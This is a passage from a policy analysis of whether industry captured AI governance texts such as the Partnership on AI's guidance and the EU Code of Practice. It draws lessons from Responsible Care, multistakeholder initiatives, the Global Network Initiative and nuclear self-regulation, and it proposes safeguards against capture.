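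There may still be an effect too small to detect, especially on accidents, which are rare. But the results suggest that audits may not make up for a weak standard. A certifier normally checks whether a company does what the standard requires. If the standard requires a procedure for reducing waste, the certifier can confirm that the procedure exists without checking whether waste has fallen. Many of PAI's practices for frontier models also require procedures, such as a process for human rights assessments, so an audit of them could have the same limits.

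King has been more positive about the programme's later years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The research may well have encouraged the association to introduce certification, but the two later studies offer little evidence that certification reduced pollution or accidents.

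### Forty multistakeholder initiatives

Responsible Care was run by companies, so its record does not show whether seats for civil society would have helped. MSI Integrity, a human rights organisation that began as a project at Harvard Law School, spent ten years studying schemes that had such seats. Its *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, including Fairtrade International and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. All 40 are in a public database that MSI Integrity built with Duke University. *The New Regulators* (2018), by the Duke Human Rights Center and MSI Integrity, introduces the database.

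The researchers interviewed hundreds of people over the decade, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and policies. For some questions they looked at only some of the initiatives. On monitoring, for example, they looked at the ten oldest and the ten newest.

| Question | What MSI Integrity found |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the governing body? | 98% of initiatives that disclose this include both industry and civil society; 13% include affected people, who never have a majority |
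| Do auditors arrive unannounced? | Most initiatives do not require it |
| Can the public read monitoring reports? | Half of the reviewed initiatives that monitor compliance publish them online |
| Does the public learn who has been disciplined? | 11 of the 18 initiatives with power to discipline members list those suspended or expelled |
| Can victims complain to the initiative? | 27 of the 40 have a procedure, and seven of those disclose specific outcomes |
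| Does the initiative measure its effect on people? | Five of the 20 oldest had done so directly in the previous five years |

MSI Integrity uses "affected people" to mean those whose rights are at stake, such as farm workers or families living near a mine. It argues that civil society groups cannot stand in for them, because few have the money or structure to represent them. These groups also have fewer resources than companies, as in the EU process, and long procedures use up what they have. The AI processes have a similar gap, since a policy institute with expertise in model evaluations may know nothing about the daily work of people who label training data.

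MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" of multistakeholder initiatives "has failed" as a way to hold companies accountable and protect people from abuse. It still saw value in them as places to learn, experiment and build trust, but thought governments should treat an initiative's existence as a sign that a law is missing.

Much of this evidence comes from written rules and public documents, which may not reflect practice. An initiative might settle disputes well in private despite a poor complaints procedure, or ignore an excellent one. Because impact studies are lacking, it is also unclear whether these schemes helped anyone, though their organisers could reasonably be expected to have found out after nearly three decades.

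### What the defenders answered

Bennett Freeman, who helped to found or run four of the best-known initiatives, called the verdict premature in the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He said the founders had meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and had seen their standards as a first baseline. He also pointed out that it is hard to prove that an initiative prevented a rights violation or saved a life. But he conceded serious flaws, such as the lack of trade unions on the board of the Fair Labor Association, which deals with conditions in clothing factories.

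*Response to MSI Integrity report*, by the sustainability standards membership body ISEAL, cites a research website that hosts more than 700 studies on standards and similar schemes. According to ISEAL, the evidence shows that standards can prevent the worst practices, raise small farmers' profits and conserve tree cover. ISEAL also thought MSI Integrity's report should have said more about differences between initiatives.

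MSI Integrity describes the outside research, most of it on farming and forestry, as mixed and inconclusive. The two positions can be reconciled, because a standard may protect trees, which satellites can count, and still fail workers who are afraid to talk to an auditor. ISEAL itself accepts that standards alone can do only so much for human rights.

Both defenders agree with MSI Integrity that voluntary schemes cannot replace law. But Freeman sees a scheme as a step that law can later reinforce, while MSI Integrity worries that it persuades people the problem is already under control. Either could be right about a particular scheme. The EU Code is backed by a law, so MSI Integrity's worry applies mainly to texts like PAI's guidance and the White House Accord.

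### The Global Network Initiative

Of the 40 initiatives, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) is especially close to the AI cases. It brings technology companies together with civil society groups, academics and investors. Its principles cover what companies should do when governments demand that they censor users or hand over user data. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all had staff in PAI's Working Group, have gone through GNI's assessments.

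These assessments are the biggest difference between GNI and PAI. GNI's *Assessment FAQ* describes how an independent assessor examines a company's internal systems and policies, then studies real cases to see how they worked. The assessor reports to GNI's board, which judges the company. Under GNI's *Assessment Toolkit* (2025), companies are assessed every two to three years and pass if they are making "a good faith effort" to follow the principles and are improving over time.

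GNI has published public reports on four rounds, and a fifth is due to finish this year. In the fourth, assessors covered 11 companies, conducted 114 interviews and reviewed 88 cases and thousands of pages of documents, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). Three of the companies that helped write PAI's guidance have therefore already let assessors examine their internal decisions on another sensitive subject.

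The test is lenient, however, because a company can act in good faith and still hand over a dissident's emails. Assessors also cannot see everything. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all passed the first round, although Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledges that companies withheld some information on the grounds that communications with their lawyers were confidential.

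Access Now, which left PAI in 2020, had earlier praised GNI's "sector-leading efforts" in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. It therefore probably did not leave PAI because it rejected working with companies in general. GNI had an easier subject, though, because companies and rights groups often both want to resist a government's demands. They have less in common when a safety rule would delay a company's own product.

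GNI has lost members too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights resigned in January 2016 over the terms on which GNI would admit a group of telecoms companies, as it explained in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016). Seven of the companies had just accepted those terms and become observers. The centre also doubted that the most active participants had "a shared vision" of GNI's mission, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights explains decision to resign membership* (2016).

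A scheme that admits more companies reaches more users, but it may have to accept members who want it to demand less. GNI's expansion at least brought more companies under review. Media Rights Agenda's *GNI Publishes Assessment Report of Member Companies* reports that the 2018–2019 round included six telecoms operators and an equipment maker. It is harder to tell whether their arrival made the board more forgiving.

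The Global Network Initiative (GNI) does not cover how companies moderate content or use customers' data for their own purposes. Freeman, one of its co-founders, admits that people often think it protects privacy and free expression online in general. An AI protocol limited to catastrophic risks could give the same false reassurance about discrimination or copyright.

### Equal votes

Some schemes try to limit companies' influence through their voting rules. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood and paper, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers with equal voting weight. A chamber of a hundred timber companies would therefore have the same total vote as a chamber of ten environmental groups. Under a similar rule, the companies that held eight of the 13 non-staff seats in PAI's Working Group would have had a third of the votes.

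Giving chambers equal votes can stop companies from pushing through a weak rule, but it works less well when civil society wants a stricter one. If every chamber must agree, each has a veto, which is more useful to those who prefer the status quo. In a voluntary scheme, companies stay free to do as they like until the members agree on a rule. MSI Integrity found the same advantage for the status quo more widely, since reformers usually need a majority or consensus to change anything.

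Voluntary schemes also do not guarantee good audits. In June 2026, FSC (2026) responded to a report that raised serious concerns about its system. It said it took seriously any doubts about certificate holders' reporting and auditors' diligence, and it referred the matter to a separate body, Assurance Services International, for investigation.

### When conduct changed

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a more successful scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators police one another's safety. They rely on work by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly effective at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and they knew the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could step in. The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission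 inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

Rees's verdict covers one industry and has no comparison group like King and Lenox's, but it fits their argument that a scheme needs penalties and that well-informed outsiders should apply them. A trade association is reluctant to punish the companies that fund it, and competition law may limit the penalties it can impose. In his later article for Tuck, King lists features of effective schemes, including impartial checks, a forum for revising the rules, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Of these, PAI clearly offers only the forum.

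Public data may matter as much as formal penalties. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that chemical companies had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Local newspapers and campaign groups can look up a factory's emissions in the Toxic Release Inventory, whether or not the factory's owner has joined a voluntary scheme. This could help explain why companies outside Responsible Care improved so much.

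Customers can also apply pressure if they are willing to write requirements into their contracts. MSI Integrity prefers schemes in which brands accept legally binding terms that workers can enforce. Similarly, a government department or bank buying access to an AI model could require the provider to follow specific practices from PAI's guidance. A breach would then have consequences even without a new law.

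### Where the comparison with AI is weak

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, whereas the EU Code's safety chapter was written for five to 15 providers. A small group is easier to watch, and each member has more reason to protect the industry's reputation, as the nuclear operators did. But those operators hardly competed with each other, while AI companies race to release better models.

AI also changes faster than the industries in these studies. King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals for ten years. A safety test for AI models may be useless after one year because every new model passes it. GNI took until October 2023 to report on assessments from 2021 and 2022. With a similar delay, an AI company might have replaced the assessed model more than once before the report came out.

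The harms from AI are also harder to count. Toxic emissions from different factories can be compared in pounds, but there is no agreed unit for manipulation or for a model's contribution to a cyberattack. The most serious harms may be too rare to show up in statistics. Li and colleagues had 15 years of data from more than a thousand facilities and could not detect an effect on chemical accidents, so a comparison of a dozen AI providers would be unlikely to detect one. Governments could make some of this work easier by requiring AI companies to publish incidents in a standard form, as the United States has required factories to do for toxic emissions since 1987.

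## Judging whether a process has been captured

Until someone collects such data, people who suspect capture have to look at how companies took part in the drafting and what the text says. They usually find that companies had seats, money or private meetings, and that the text is weak. The companies' involvement may not have caused the weakness, so a fair test has to check whether it did and consider what else could have weakened the text.

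### What would count as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Both parts are necessary. If a company persuades drafters to drop a useless safety test, that isn't capture, because the public loses nothing. A bad clause that drafters write without industry influence is an ordinary policy failure.

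People disagree about what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy and legal certainty. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. A clause that delays a release for more testing serves some of these goals at the expense of others. Critics can avoid having to settle this disagreement by judging a convener against the aims it has announced. For example, the AI Act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights as well as safety, so critics can judge the EU Code's treatment of discrimination against those aims.

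It is also hard to show that companies caused the outcome. Tran and colleagues cite a warning from Daniel Carpenter, who studies regulation, that a rule can match a group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator. The drafters may have reached the same view for their own reasons. Knowing that a request came before a change helps, but other possible reasons for the change still need checking.

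In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, large companies seek strict rules, such as licences, to keep competitors out. Most of the experts interviewed worried instead that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It warns that many other interests, including lawyers and media companies, could try to sway an AI regulator. Publishers had money at stake in the EU Code too, so a copyright clause that pleases them is not necessarily good for the public.

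### Four forms of capture

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and other civil society groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
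|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Hosting workshops for policymakers on which risks matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and their training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting the engineers who build models as the real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
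| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending a US agency many comments on its draft |

These channels can produce four main forms of capture in a drafting process. The most familiar form works through material interest. A convener may depend on a company's grants, a contractor may want the company's business, and an official may hope for a job there.

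Companies can also control what drafters know by withholding an awkward test result or publicising only their most responsible projects. One expert pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they have the best statistics, and that for the other side "it feels like you're just losing".

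Influence through shared culture and status is harder to detect, because nobody has to ask for anything. Drafters who admire engineers, or once worked with them, may accept a claim from a laboratory that they would question if it came from a trade union. An employee of a European think tank said some politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

Agenda-setting can limit a text before anyone meets to write it, as PAI's decision to start with deployment did. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) describes something similar in the US Senate, based on six hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and some of their accounts of AI made other approaches to governing it look infeasible or even anti-American. The analysis shows who supplied the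 early ideas, but not whether senators would have thought differently after hearing from other people.

The interview counts show which channels experts noticed but don't measure how much effect each one had. The list of channels may have prompted some answers, the sample was small and not random, and the study covered only harmful influence on US policy. The interviews took place before drafting of the EU Code began. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many were concerned about industry's influence. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that companies have already captured that policy.

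Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and call the problem an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. But they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and they had collected 25 of the articles because they were about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those 25 and in only 3% of the other 75, which all came from Reuters.

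Two researchers labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled the differences by discussion. So even people working from the same definitions often disagree about which mechanisms an article shows. Birhane and colleagues also write that drafters diluted the EU Code at each stage until its human rights protections were optional, but this describes the third draft better than the final text.

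### Testing the argument for capture

The case against both AI processes rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies hold the knowledge that drafters need.
2. Companies fund the process or supply its staff.
3. Companies can refuse to sign, and the convener wants their signatures.
4. The text therefore settles near what the companies already do.

The first premise is true of some subjects. For example, only a laboratory knows how long its tests take before a release. But outsiders know a great deal about how discrimination affects job applicants, or how authors discover that a dataset contains their books. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. In the US comments on AI rules that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses did not supply more technical information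 than other groups.

During drafting, the EU Code kept its requirement for outside evaluation, with exceptions, but dropped discrimination from its compulsory list of risks and removed the check on third-party datasets. If the companies' influence came mainly from private knowledge, the Code should have weakened most on technical testing. Something other than private knowledge probably explains the two removals.

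The second premise fits PAI, with its founding grants and company-heavy Working Group, better than the publicly funded EU process, though the AI Office's contractors had ties to providers. But knowing who had seats and who paid them does not show who could change the text. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including PAI. These organisations expected involving outsiders to bring several benefits, including a fairer balance of decision-making power. However, the paper's survey of 130 AI practitioners and its ten interviews found that companies mostly involved people for commercial reasons, such as serving customers better.

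A review of 80 research articles about software projects with outside participants found that most of the projects gave these participants no say over the core objectives. Building software is different from writing rules, but civil society groups on a drafting committee can be in the same position. A group that may only improve the wording of a clause has less power than one that can ask whether the clause should exist.

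Whether the third premise holds depends on how much the convener wants signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had made the big companies' signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let the companies weaken the Code by threatening not to sign. The Commission could instead have given the Code general validity without anyone's signature, in a stricter version if it wished.

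A company's threat not to sign gives it no leverage if it will refuse anyway, because drafters gain nothing by softening a clause for it. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. PAI did not ask companies to sign its guidance, but it did need them to use it.

The conclusion is only partly right. Much of PAI's text on safeguards and testing repeated what companies had already written or promised, and the additions did not require them to give up a release. The EU Code goes further. For example, it normally requires independent evaluators, whereas the companies' own safety frameworks gave outsiders very little say in evaluation.

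Even a protocol that copies the best companies' practices may change what other companies do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into rules, because this saves them new costs and forces competitors to meet the same standard. The public benefits if those practices are good, but loses out if the rules then stay the same while models become more dangerous.

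The premises give good reasons to expect pressure towards a weak text. How far the text moved has to come from the drafts.

### Whether voluntary rules hold back law

A protocol can also do harm by persuading legislators to wait. Yew and Judge make this argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) about the "if-then" commitments in companies' safety frameworks. A company promises to add certain safeguards if tests show a dangerous capability. It presents the tests as rigorous enough for this purpose, but also says that the science of testing is too young for strict laws. Governments, companies and universities then put more work into the science, which makes the voluntary commitments look more credible and a law less urgent. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters use a controlled fire to fight an uncontrolled one.

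One example is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. In 2024 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the youth of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A company can hold this view and still rely on safety tests internally, because a test may be good enough to justify extra caution but too unreliable to justify a fine. The argument would look more like a tactic if companies kept repeating it after the tests had improved.

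Yew and Judge describe a second function that these safety measures can have. They do not claim that the measures fail to protect anyone, and they do not count the laws that would otherwise have passed.

Economic theory suggests when displacement is likely. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models a contest between a company, activists who can boycott it and, in one version, a public regulator. Without a regulator, activists keep up a costly boycott to make the company regulate itself. When there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, and activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. A company therefore has most reason to adopt a voluntary text when a law is a real possibility, as it was for AI in 2023.

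In experimental research on environmental policy rather than AI, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

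The AI texts do not clearly meet that condition. Nobody outside PAI knows who has adopted its guidance, and both the EU Code and the White House Accord lack the signatures of some large providers. But only a handful of companies make the most capable models, so near-complete participation would be easier to reach than in most industries. Reaching it would make the texts more likely to reassure legislators.

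Events in California fit a milder version of the argument. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 even though the bill covered only a narrow class of models and the US government had accepted that industry-centred expertise should lead AI regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and signed a replacement, SB 53, exactly a year later. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a highly critical personal newsletter, lists what the new law left out, including third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down. The deadline for reporting incidents went from 72 hours to 15 days.

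Voluntary frameworks did not prevent a law, but the law that passed largely requires companies to publish the kind of framework that several already had. Those frameworks may have given legislators a workable starting point, or they may have made a weaker law look sufficient. The veto alone is not enough to tell which, because the governor could have had other reasons for it.

The EU Code did not displace the AI Act, which came first and created the Code. However, the drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list partly because the Act's rules on finished systems were supposed to deal with it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has since postponed those rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Nothing suggests that the Code caused the delay, but for now people have less of the protection the drafters were relying on.

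### Other reasons for a weak text

Compromise tends to produce cautious wording, whoever takes part. If it were the main cause of such wording, demands from every side would have been weakened, and clauses would be vaguest where civil society groups also disagreed with one another. The removal of the EU dataset check partly fits this explanation, because the chair said that all categories of stakeholder had criticised it. The change to how discrimination was treated does not fit well, because the drafters adopted the position that Google and Microsoft had requested. PAI has not published which clauses its members disputed, so readers cannot tell whether the explanation fits its case.

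Some clauses may be weak because nobody knows how to write a better one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's performance on safety tests does not indicate how it will behave after release, so regulators cannot rely on these tests as they do on crash tests for cars. If that is right, a precise pass mark could give false reassurance. But technical limits explain only the clauses that depend on measurement. A company can already disclose a model's architecture or ask a data broker where its books came from. Technical limits also become a less convincing explanation if a clause stays vague through several revisions after better tests exist.

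Pressure from governments is harder to distinguish from capture. The US mission to the EU opposed the Code, and the Commission was promising not to add burdens. On 11 February 2025 it also listed a planned directive on liability for harm from AI among the proposals it would withdraw. Verfassungsblog (2025) found the timing troubling, because the US vice-president, JD Vance, had just attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris. The Code's drafters had no control over the directive, so its withdrawal suggests that a wider political change affected both the directive and the Code.

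But companies lobby governments as well as drafters. Google and Microsoft had included their request on discrimination in papers for EU governments. If companies persuaded officials to press for a weaker Code, they still influenced the result indirectly. Officials may instead have acted for reasons of trade or diplomacy, and most of the letters and meeting records that could show which happened are not public.

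Finally, civil society groups may have had too little time to defend every clause. In that case, the weakest clauses should be those nobody objected to, and better-staffed groups should have done better. Publishers and other copyright holders, many of them businesses, did win back firmer wording on models that reproduce protected works. But people objected promptly and publicly to the handling of discrimination, so lack of time does not explain that part of the third draft. It may explain smaller losses that no one noticed. A convener that knows groups are short of time and does nothing also makes it easier for companies to get their way, even if it does not mean to.

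### The two cases compared

The same five questions can be put to both processes.

| Question | PAI Guidance | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block a clause? | Unknown. PAI's staff wrote the text, and it has described no votes or vetoes | The chairs chose the wording, and the Commission had to find the Code adequate. Companies could threaten not to sign |
| Who saw drafts first? | Probably the steering committee and Working Group. Whether some companies saw text before other members is unknown | The first three drafts were public. Companies' early access to the final text is alleged but unconfirmed |
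| Which way did contested clauses move? | Unknown, because PAI has not published its working drafts | Weaker on discrimination and datasets; firmer on copying protected works; mixed on outside evaluation |
| What must companies do that they did not do before? | Nothing is compulsory. Human rights assessments and emissions reporting went beyond the companies' earlier joint texts | Providers of the most capable models must normally use independent evaluators. How many already did is unknown |
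| Who checks? | Nobody outside the company | The AI Office, which has published no findings on compliance |

The evidence on the EU Code suggests that companies strongly influenced particular clauses but did not control the whole text. The change on discrimination matched the companies' request and went against one of the Act's aims, though the final text partly reversed it. The dataset check was removed and not restored, but companies were not its only critics, and the drafters kept other duties that providers disliked.

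It is not yet known whether the Code's weakened duty on discrimination will last. If the Commission revises the Code and restores a firm duty, the companies will have won only a delay. If the high-risk rules are postponed again and the Code stays as it is, the case that the companies captured the process will be much stronger.

Outsiders cannot judge PAI's process in the same way, because they cannot trace a disputed sentence to its source. With these gaps in the record, PAI can't show that its civil society members changed the text, which is the main thing a multistakeholder body needs to show. The gaps don't show that companies controlled the text, however.

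### What defenders reply

Defenders of the EU process point out that companies complained about the Code and that Meta refused to sign it, when a captured text should presumably have pleased them. But complaints are weak evidence, because complaining has few consequences for a company. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google once said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to erasure, and that it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They say carmakers have likewise protested against emission targets and met them soon afterwards. Refusing to sign has greater consequences, so it is better evidence. But if Meta decided months before the text was final, we can infer little from its refusal about how demanding the final text was.

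Another reply is that critics who leave only make the text weaker. That may be true of any one group, and it is why several stayed in the EU process despite their doubts. But a convener that expects every group to stay has little reason to treat them better. Companies gained leverage because they could withhold something the Commission wanted. One civil society group leaving near the end gets only a day of news coverage. Several groups could gain leverage as the companies did if they agreed early on a condition, such as receiving minutes before the next deadline, and said publicly that they would leave together if the convener did not meet it.

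Defenders also say that a voluntary text can become the basis of law. California's requirement for published frameworks is an example, and the EU Code already affects how a regulator judges companies. This gives civil society groups a good reason to care about voluntary texts, but it also makes early capture more harmful. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that choice is greatest when people first introduce a technology and shrinks as they invest in it. If legislators copy a weak clause because companies already follow it, the weakness becomes part of the law, and nobody is required to fix it. A legislature using such a text should therefore ask what the drafters removed as well as what they kept.

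*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that special interests could sway a central AI agency too. They could, but an agency may still be safer than a multistakeholder body because it usually has to work under public law, which gives outsiders ways to find out what it is doing and to object. Critics of the Partnership on AI (PAI) lacked these.

### Safeguards for each form of capture

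Control of information is the easiest form to address. A convener can publish comments, minutes of every meeting with companies, and a reason for each important change. It can also ask companies to support claims about cost or feasibility with evidence that an independent expert can inspect in confidence. These measures make influence easier to detect. For example, campaigners used registers of senior Commission officials' meetings to calculate that 77% of the officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. An interviewee gave this figure to Wei and colleagues.

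Detecting influence does not necessarily reduce it. Most of the experts interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb it, though one thought US laws on lobbying and foreign agents worked because officials enforced them strictly. Giving written reasons can also become a formality, as it sometimes does when US agencies answer public comments.

To guard against capture by material interest, a convener can limit its total income from the companies its text covers, cap each company's share, and require drafters and contractors to declare their ties. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for the organisations that study and audit AI. Birhane and colleagues point to efforts to resist the tobacco, drug and oil industries, including calls for binding rules on contact between government and industry. Such limits seem sensible, but nobody has tested whether they would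 produce stronger AI protocols. PAI would also have to replace the lost income, probably with money from foundations or governments that have interests of their own.

To stop companies from setting the agenda, conveners need to involve other groups before choosing the subject. A policy executive at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone has drafted a proposal may be the most important, because it determines what the text will look like. Civil society groups and people affected by AI systems could help choose the questions for the first workshop and have the right to add a subject that the companies would prefer to avoid.

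Small organisations would need money to take part properly. A convener could pay them a fixed daily rate from a fund that it cannot withdraw in response to criticism. Payment would let more of them attend, but Kallina and colleagues' findings suggest that attendance alone may achieve little. Participants must also be able to change the aims of the work. No AI convener appears to have compared a text written with paid participants to one written with unpaid participants.

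Shared culture is the hardest form of capture to prevent, and many interviewees thought there was little anyone could do about it directly. Conveners can recruit drafters from different professions and ask someone outside the field to challenge each draft. The best protection may be to make drafters explain their decisions to people who don't share their assumptions.

Outside verification addresses a different risk, that companies agree to a good text and then ignore it. Verification can also be captured, just as drafting can. Yew and Judge compare company-backed AI evaluators to the credit rating agencies that gave banks' bonds good ratings because the banks were paying them. Some checks may also need more authority than a voluntary scheme has. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated the feasibility of twenty ways of governing deployed AI models in each of four settings, but did not test them in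 practice. Only three of the 80 ratings were "structurally blocked", and all three were for industry self-regulation.

Other industries offer more direct evidence. Certification made no detectable difference to Responsible Care's results, while the more successful nuclear scheme had a regulator's backing. An AI auditor would therefore need a demanding standard to check against, independence from the company it audits, and a regulator that can act on its findings.
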